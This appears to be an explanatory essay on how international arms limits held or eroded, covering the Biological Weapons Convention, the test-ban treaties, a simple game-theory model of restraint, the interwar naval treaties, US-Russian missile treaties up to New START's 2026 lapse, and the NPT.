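# Can international limits on dangerous technology last? How bans and caps have held or failed as actors, incentives and capabilities changed

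## What it means to keep a line, and what puts pressure on it

International limits on dangerous technology are agreements in which states promise not to build, test, spread or use a technology beyond a stated point. Since the 1920s, governments have set such limits on battleships, strategic missiles, nuclear explosions, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Scientists and governments have also restricted editing human genes in ways that children would inherit, and some now argue for limits on artificial intelligence. Some of these limits have held for decades, but others failed within a few years or lost their effect while still legally in force.

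How long a limit lasted depends on what counts as lasting. States can break a treaty while it is in force, or obey one that is not in force. Two Cold War agreements illustrate the difference.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which outlaws weapons made from germs and toxins, entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union had helped to write it. But Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme was illegal from 1975, but it continued while the Convention stayed in force, with 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. When Boris Yeltsin took office in 1992,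 American pressure led to a public admission that the programme had continued until March of that year.

The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, professed to respect the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's cap for some fourteen years before it had legal force. They signed the treaty in July 1974, agreeing to hold no underground nuclear test with a yield above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified it for many years. The Federation of American Scientists records that each country announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime, and that the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The broadcaster PBS also dates the informal observance from 1976.

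They may not have respected it equally. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit during this same period. Findings about compliance can always be contested, and a state can also deny a violation it once admitted. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that, after the admissions of the Yeltsin years, Russia's official position became that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg's evidence, which includes Politburo documents, makes that denial very hard to credit. The charge that Soviet tests exceeded the limit is weaker, because it rested on measurements from a distance.

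### Lines, durability and erosion

A governance line is an agreed limit beyond which states may not develop, make, test, spread or use a technology. Its durability is how long it is both in force and obeyed. Erosion is the loss of a line's effect, which can happen because states leave the agreement, break it or reinterpret it, or because technology gets around it, often well before the text lapses. By this measure, the ban on biological weapons had no durability in the Soviet Union, even though the treaty remained in force. The durability of the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests is counted only from December 1990, when the cap entered into force. This strict standard leaves out real restraint under agreements that governments never ratified, so legal status and conduct need to be examined separately.

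Lines also differ in the step at which they stop a technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but let states make and store them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) effectively prohibits their development, production, acquisition, transfer, retention, stockpiling and use, according to the small UN office that serves the treaty (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2026). That list does not include research. A British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but Leitenberg records that the Americans and Soviets deleted both provisions.

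Other lines ban a single activity. Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose, but does not stop states from owning warheads they have already built (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A numerical cap permits the technology but limits its quantity or size, as the 150-kiloton threshold did.

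The step that a limit forbids affects how visible a violation will be. A state that uses a banned weapon in war reveals it to its enemy, but a state may develop one in an ordinary laboratory, especially if the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and forbidden applications. Caps add another difficulty because the parties have to agree on how to count or measure what is limited. The threshold treaty allowed a test of 140 kilotons but not one of 160, and observers abroad had to tell the two apart by their effects.

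### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the title makes no legal difference, so a "convention" or a "protocol" can be just as binding. States usually become bound in two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which shows that it intends to continue the process and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, normally after getting any approval it needs at home. Even then, the treaty has to enter into force under the conditions set out in its text. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications, and some require ratification by particular states. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it.

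These distinctions matter for the 1996 test ban. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to Gungor (2026), *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them have not, so strictly speaking it has no parties yet. Even so, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

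Verification is how parties check one another's compliance, using tools such as inspections, sensors and declarations. It sometimes decides whether a treaty enters into force. The two governments had to agree on a way to check yields before they could ratify the threshold treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the final ratification to the Joint Verification Experiments, in which nuclear experts from each country assessed the other's measurement methods. States limit the checking they accept because an inspector who can detect cheating can often learn military secrets too.

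### Three pressures

States draw a line for the reasons they have at the time, based on the technology they know. The states involved, their reasons and the technology can all change later.

New actors are states, or in some fields companies and laboratories, that become able to cross a line they never agreed to. New START, the last treaty to cap the strategic nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without formal limits for the first time since the 1970s. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's limits for a while longer. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, Washington showed no interest because it did not want to restrict its own forces while China was building up, and it will now consider new limits only if China joins. China's buildup thus made the treaty less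 valuable to the United States, even though China had never been a party to it.

Incentives can also shift among the original participants. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. AP reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests and said he had ordered American testing to start "on an equal basis", and that a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, answered that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Each government's belief about the others' conduct had changed, and with it the value of its own restraint, though neither statement was prompted by a new kind of bomb. The Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov has described the same conditional restraint. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that he urged nuclear powers to keep their voluntary moratoria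 (pauses that each government declares for itself), thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests, and recalled that Russia would answer any test with countermeasures.

Changes in capability alter what a state would gain by crossing a line. Before 1972 the American and Soviet programmes used classical selection to breed germs that were hardier, more virulent or resistant to antibiotics, and tried to alter the surface of the organisms so that vaccines and detectors would miss them. The later Soviet programme, Leitenberg writes, aimed to pursue the same goals with the new techniques of molecular genetics. Breaking the ban now promised more than it had when diplomats negotiated it. The new techniques had not yet delivered much by 1990, when Soviet stockpiles still consisted of classical strains, but the prospect was enough to sustain a very large programme.

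New capabilities can also make a line easier to keep. In the early 1970s both superpowers were fitting missiles with several warheads, each of which could strike a separate target, and this greatly reduced the need for tests of extremely high yield. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the idea of a cap on yields arose in that setting, and that both governments also wanted an agreement for the sake of détente, the easing of relations between them. The 150-kiloton cap thus restricted tests that each side had already begun to want less, which probably helps to explain why both observed it for so long without ratifying it.

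### When restraint pays

No world police force enforces these agreements. A line is self-enforcing if each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the others would respond to a breach. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives a simple condition for this.

In a simple model, two states decide in each period, say a year, whether to keep to the line or cross it. While both keep to it, each receives a payoff R per period. A state that crosses undetected while the other holds back receives T, the temptation payoff. Once the other side finds out, the agreement collapses for good, both states cross, and each receives P per period. The interesting case is T > R > P, where cheating is tempting and collapse is worse than mutual restraint. A state gives the next period a weight d, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. At d = 0.9,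 a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

A state that keeps to the line for ever receives

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

If it crosses and the other side discovers this after one period, it receives T once and P from then on:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

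d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the extra payoff from one period of cheating, and the denominator is the drop in payoff from successful cheating to collapse. The smaller the gain relative to the drop, the less a state has to care about the future to refrain from cheating.

Suppose a state gets R = 3 in each period when both sides keep the line, T = 5 in the period when it crosses alone, and P = 1 in each period after that. It values each period's payoff at a fraction d of the same payoff one period earlier. Restraint is at least as good as crossing if d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/4, or 0.5. A state with d = 0.6 keeps the line, because restraint is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5 to it and crossing is worth 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5. If a technical advance raised T to 9, the threshold would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. The same state would then cross, because crossing would be worth 10.5 and restraint still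 only 7.5.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If T is again 5 but the violation stays hidden for three periods, the cheat collects T three times before P sets in. The condition becomes d³ ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.79. In general, if discovery takes k periods, the condition is dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Other changes work through the same formula. The table alters one term at a time and leaves the rest as in the base case.

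| What changes | Term | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1, discovery after one period) | none | 0.50 |
| Crossing promises more | T rises to 9 | 0.75 |
| An outsider arms, so mutual restraint protects less | R falls to 2 | 0.75 |
| Collapse looks less costly | P rises to 2 | 0.67 |
| Discovery takes longer | k rises to 3 | 0.79 |
| Crossing loses most of its appeal | T falls to 3.5 | 0.20 |

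New actors mainly lower R. In the American view of New START, a cap shared with Russia provided less security once China was expanding its forces. Each additional party also has its own payoffs, and because every party has to meet the condition separately, the line depends on the restraint of the state with the most to gain from breaking it or the least patience. Changed incentives can alter any of the payoffs. They can also change d, since a government that fears for its survival this year, or expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway, will put little weight on later rewards.

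Changes in capabilities affect T and the time to discovery. Molecular genetics raised the expected T of a biological weapons programme, while missiles with several warheads lowered the T of very large nuclear tests. If T falls as far as R, the threshold drops to zero and a state will keep to the line however little it cares about the future. Investment can shorten the time to discovery. In September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, told reporters that its monitoring network can already detect even a relatively small nuclear weapon explosion anywhere in the world, according to AP. But the US has voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019 and the matter remains unsettled, so detection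 at the lowest yields can evidently still be improved.

The Soviet biological programme illustrates how much delayed discovery can matter. About fourteen and a half years passed between the Convention's entry into force and October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Western governments had suspicions before then, but his debriefing led to the first joint British and American demand that Moscow end the programme. With the base-case payoffs and a delay of fourteen years, restraint would require a yearly d of about 0.95, roughly equivalent to a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. A fairly patient government would therefore have been close to indifferent between restraint and cheating. The payoffs are invented, and the calculation cannot explain the Soviet decision. It only illustrates how far slow discovery can undo the deterrent effect of a future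 collapse.

### Where the model falls short

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. If holding back alone is worse than P, a state that expects the other to cross does best to cross as well, however patient it is. Mutual crossing is then also a stable outcome, and we can't predict from the numbers alone which of the two will occur. Even false accusations of secret testing are therefore dangerous, because they can lead a state to expect the other to cross. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any return to testing could trigger tests by others (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

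The Soviet case also contradicts the model's assumption that an agreement collapses once cheating is discovered. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Leitenberg writes, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership on as many as fifteen occasions to close the programme, without success. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was any treaty, and it did not resume making them, evidently because it saw little to gain from them. This made American compliance very secure, but it also meant that Moscow had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. The formula depends on that threat, which is missing when one party would comply whatever the other did.

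Decision-makers act on what they believe the payoffs to be. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also used a double agent to pass on claims that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. A Soviet leader who believed these claims would have thought R was much lower than it was. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he consulted, but those date from 1986 to 1992 and so are poor evidence about a choice made in 1971.

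A state's choice to keep or break a limit is also a bargain among offices that want different things and have different information, which the model leaves out by giving each state a single T and a single d. A small circle of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept the Soviet programme going. They would have lost budgets and positions if it had closed, whatever closure did for the country. Military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme, although the documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew it existed and denied it to Western leaders.

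Governments also change, and a new one may not want what its predecessor wanted or control the same people. Richard Nixon's administration ended a biological weapons programme that earlier US administrations had built up. Yeltsin promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the Soviet programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. He apparently thought a decree would be enough, but the officers stayed in their posts. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outside inspectors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

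## Numerical limits between rival powers: warships and strategic missiles

Caps among a few great powers come closest to the simple model of two states that watch each other and respond. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past attempts to restrain weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that agreements are easier to achieve when they need fewer countries, and that some succeed only until technology or politics changes. Two series of caps succeeded only until such changes. Five navies limited their battleships between the world wars, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their nuclear missiles and the defences against them.

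### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large battle fleets, and they met in Washington to avoid the cost of an arms race. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy, which took effect on 17 August 1923. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of its aircraft carriers.

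| Power | Capital ships (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship totals for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* gives 1.75 for France and Italy, but their 175,000 tons was exactly a third of the 525,000 allowed to the United States and Britain. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers agreed to scrap many of their ships and, with a few named exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years from November 1921. Japan gave up fourteen capital ships it had begun or planned. The United States, Britain and Japan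 also froze their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies whose ships carried more of it because they had to cross oceans. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says that no ship was ever really in this condition but calls the definition a useful compromise.

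The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each power had to tell the others the names, dimensions, building dates and standard displacement of its new capital ships and carriers. Foreign observers could count a rival's battleships and estimate the size of their guns, but they had to take the declared displacement largely on trust.

### Cruisers and false tonnages

The treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. American negotiators had proposed a cap on the total for cruisers, destroyers and other surface ships, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity, but the final text left it out. Navies then competed in building cruisers, many of them at the per-ship limit. The United States alone built 18 heavy and nine light cruisers under the naval treaties. The treaty also let each power convert two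 capital ships into large aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The American and Japanese navies did so and gained early experience with the kind of ship that later displaced the battleship.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to extend limits to smaller warships. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the treaty allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500 tons, with no destroyer above 1,850 tons. Japan's destroyer allowance was 70 per cent of the American one, compared with 60 per cent for capital ships. The treaty's first article, reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in replacing capital ships through 1936. France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships.

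Some of the new cruisers weighed more than their governments admitted. Naval Gazing reports extensive cheating and calls Japan's Mogami class probably the most egregious breach of the tonnage limit. Italy's Zara class also weighed well over 10,000 tons. Designers could use a hidden thousand tons for armour or engines with little risk of exposure. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* judges that the powers respected the limits. That is too generous about cruiser weights, but it is fair about battleship numbers, since no party secretly built an extra battleship.

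### Japan gives notice

Japan accepted the smaller share in 1922 over the objections of part of its navy, but by 1934 the objectors had prevailed. Press Association's *No Ratios* reported a speech that November in which Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, proposed replacing the ratios with a common upper limit for all navies. He delivered Japan's formal notice on 29 December. His accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or sharply reduce "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly and acted alone because they refused.

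Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, answered the same day in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934). He wanted equal security, and argued that equal armaments could not provide it for countries with different defensive needs. The two positions were hard to reconcile. The American fleet had to cover two oceans and the British fleet a worldwide empire, so a Japanese navy of the same size would have been the strongest in the western Pacific. But Japanese officers believed the ratio made their navy permanently inferior.

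Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any one power could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on that date. The limits therefore bound all five powers, including Japan, for another two years, and the treaty lapsed after thirteen years and four months in force.

Japan was not obviously better off without the treaty. *Washington Naval Treaty* recounts that Isoroku Yamamoto, the naval officer who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, wanted Japan to stay in it. He had worked in Washington and believed that American industry could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three, so the ratio restrained the United States more than Japan. In the terms of the earlier model, he thought the payoff from collapse (P) was much lower than his colleagues supposed, and the Pacific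 War proved him right.

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in 1936. It kept limits on the size of individual ships but abandoned those on total tonnage (Naval Gazing, 2019). It also lowered the maximum gun caliber from 16 inches to 14, on condition that all five Washington powers signed by April 1937. Japan did not sign, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

### Missile defences and a disputed missile

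The American and Soviet treaties had stronger means of checking than the naval ones, and some of them lasted much longer.

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | Missile defences: two sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and radars |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | Satellites, data exchanges, and on-site inspections until 2001 |
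| START | December 1994 to December 2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and shared missile-test data |
| New START | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers in all | Satellites, up to 18 inspections a year, and data exchanges |

The ABM Treaty restricted defences because they encourage an opponent to build more missiles to be sure that enough get through. A five-year agreement signed with the treaty froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, and both countries went on fitting more warheads to each missile. Naval powers had similarly competed in the 1920s by building cruisers, whose numbers were not limited.

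The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, when the treaty required such radars to stand on its borders facing outward. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet government conceded the violation in 1989 and took down the radar, and the treaty survived. Because satellites could see the radar, this breach was much easier to reverse than the hidden Soviet biological weapons programme of the same years.

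The treaty ended because the United States wanted defences against countries outside it, such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Russia did not respond by abandoning the limits on long-range missiles, but in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, as answers to the American decision. The end of the treaty had thus encouraged weapons that, Fox News (2026) reports, New START did not limit.

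The INF Treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Both could still keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was just under 500 km, the treaty's lower limit, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission, a joint body for compliance disputes, met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the matter.

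American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, held many missiles in the banned range. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia has since deployed the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, including in Belarus, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Рекорд за 9 років* (2026).

### New START and its suspension

New START replaced START, lowering the limits and changing how warheads were counted. START had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could check a sample. But each bomber counted as one warhead, because bombers do not normally have weapons aboard. In *Is 720 the new 700?*, an early estimate of the planned American force, Lewis (2010) therefore counts 60 bombers as 60 warheads, although each can carry many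 more.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, three years before the cap expired, Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also halted the data exchanges but promised to respect the limits.

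The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts weapons stored at bomber bases as "deployed" warheads, so its totals are higher than the treaty's. UNIAN reports SIPRI's estimates for Russia as 1,588 in 2022, 1,718 in 2025 and 1,796 in January 2026, while the American total stayed at about 1,770. Even without bomber weapons, the latest Russian estimate is 1,596 warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, which is 46 above the treaty's limit of 1,550.

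An outside estimate can easily be off by 3 per cent, so this does not establish a breach. Inspections and data exchanges would have let American officials check. An ABC News report carried by the radio station WHEE says Washington accused Russia of violating the treaty's inspection rules, but never of exceeding its numerical limits.

### Three accounts of the lapse

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. So in September 2025 Putin proposed an informal promise to keep to the limits for another year. Donald Trump at first called it a good idea, but according to the Kremlin, the US government never officially replied.

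The US government's explanation focuses on what the treaty left out. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", citing China's build-up and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said that Russia was grossly violating it. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China denies the US accusation that it conducted secret nuclear tests.

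The Kremlin regretted the lapse and blamed it on the unanswered offer. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed it on American readiness to use spare nuclear capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He apparently meant the ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Russia also wants Britain and France in any wider agreement. China expressed regret too but refused to take part in disarmament talks, and a foreign ministry spokesman said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join at this stage.

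Each account leaves something out. Russia had itself stopped the checks that made the limits credible. The American argument about China explains why Washington wanted a different treaty, but not why it let the old limits lapse before it had one. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told ABC that another year of limits would have kept Russia under control while Washington planned its response to China. China can fairly point out that its arsenal is smaller, but that arsenal has also been growing the fastest.

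### A rising power outside the cap

China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, 34 of them deployed, according to UNIAN's account of SIPRI figures. Its arsenal is far smaller than the American one, but if the United States plans to deter Russia and China at once, a number of warheads that looked sufficient against Russia alone may no longer seem enough.

How soon that happens is uncertain. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, cites SIPRI estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. The January estimate was only about 20 higher, which suggests that growth slowed, but China's arsenal is secretive and the estimates are too rough for one year's change to prove much. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

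Bringing China into a treaty would require a formula for setting each country's limit, and the naval treaties show why that is difficult. A ratio based on present forces would make China permanently inferior, as the 5:3 ratio did Japan. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would treat all three countries equally but allow China to expand its arsenal enormously. Unlike Japan in 1922, China has never accepted a cap, and Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that it will not do so until the United States and Russia have substantially reduced their arsenals.

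Counting launchers might be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes that all three countries voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept an equal limit without giving up anything it now plans. But the limit would do little at first to slow China's buildup, and it would leave warheads uncounted.

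### Since February 2026

Reports conflicted in the first days after the lapse. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms during negotiations, White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said, "Not to my knowledge." Russia had already declared that it was no longer bound by the warhead limit. The two countries did restore high-level military contact, suspended since 2021, and their negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi that arms talks should start soon.

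Talks did not start, and Kommersant reported in August that no dialogue was under way and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In October, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation extremely dangerous and urged talks, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it gave no time frame and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying a formal dialogue would begin, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, Kommersant reported. Later that month,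 Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned, though the foreign ministries could still arrange further steps, according to the news agency Bashinform.

Under older agreements that still operate, the United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches, and each keeps a centre open around the clock for urgent messages. These arrangements reduce the risk of misunderstanding but do not limit the number of weapons.

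Neither country now publishes totals for its strategic forces, so it is hard to tell what they have added since February. The latest SIPRI estimates date from January, so the Russian increase they record came before the treaty expired. SIPRI expects both deployed forces to grow, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Russia would mainly put more warheads on each modernised missile. The United States could add warheads to existing launchers or bring empty ones back into use. Lynn Rusten, a former American negotiator, told Fox News that each side could add several hundred warheads, though it would take time.

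### What the caps achieved

The best evidence that the naval treaty restrained anyone is that three of its members began new battleships within a year of its lapse. Britain began two on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended, and the United States and Japan each began one later that year. The Japanese ship, Yamato, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, both far beyond the old limits. These navies had evidently wanted new battleships but held back while the treaty was in force. The treaty spared its members more than a decade of spending on ships that aircraft would soon make obsolete, though it did not prevent a Pacific war.

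New START's effect is harder to isolate. The United States and Russia kept their forces close to the ceiling, although both could have deployed more. This fits Gottemoeller's claim that the legal limits restrained any Russian build-up, but it also fits the possibility that neither country wanted many more warheads.

Arms control treaties also deserve only part of the credit for the fall in nuclear arsenals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits decades of American and Russian diplomacy with helping to cut the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80 per cent. But the United States drastically reduced its short-range nuclear weapons after the Cold War, though no treaty capped them. The end of the rivalry would probably have produced large cuts even without treaties. The treaties made the cuts predictable and gave each side a reliable count of the other's forces.

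That count failed early. New START's inspections lasted nine years, while its numerical limits lasted fifteen, apart from the doubt about Russia's last months. Rusten expects the United States to know less about Russian forces over time, and governments unsure of a rival's numbers tend to plan for the higher estimate.

Expiry after fourteen or fifteen years is weak evidence that a treaty failed, because New START's negotiators never intended it to run longer. START also ran for fifteen years, and when it expired in December 2009 the two governments were already negotiating its replacement, which took effect fourteen months later. In 1936 the attempt to replace the naval limits failed because Japan would not sign, and the powers that did sign gave up limits on total tonnage. The position in late November 2026 was closer to that of 1936, because nearly ten months after New START expired, the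 United States and Russia had not begun to negotiate a successor and China still refused to join one.

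## Limits on the spread and testing of nuclear weapons

While the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated caps on their own missiles, they also tried to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when four countries had tested a bomb, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

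Kennedy was warning of a danger and wanted support for a test ban, so his figure is a high baseline. Even so, dozens of countries have since acquired the industry and scientists to build a bomb, but very few have built one. Most historians think six countries, including Israel, had the bomb by 1970, when the treaty against its spread entered into force. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built bombs since. South Africa gave up its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

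### An unequal bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its parties into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not transfer their weapons to others, but the treaty sets no deadline for them to disarm. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all parties to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

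The non-nuclear states were also making a bargain with one another. Many worried less about the American or Soviet arsenal than about a neighbour that might build a bomb. Such a state's payoff from restraint (R in the earlier model) depends on whether its regional rivals also refrain from building one, and inspections offer some assurance that they do. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

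The treaty was originally set to run for 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely as part of a package that also promised a complete test ban by 1996, a stronger review process and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension removed the risk that the treaty would expire, as New START later did. But the non-nuclear states lost their best means of pressure, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the five nuclear-weapon states did not disarm.

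### The material that inspectors count

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must separate it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but no state can build one without one of these materials. They are therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input that every violator needs and that others can monitor or withhold.

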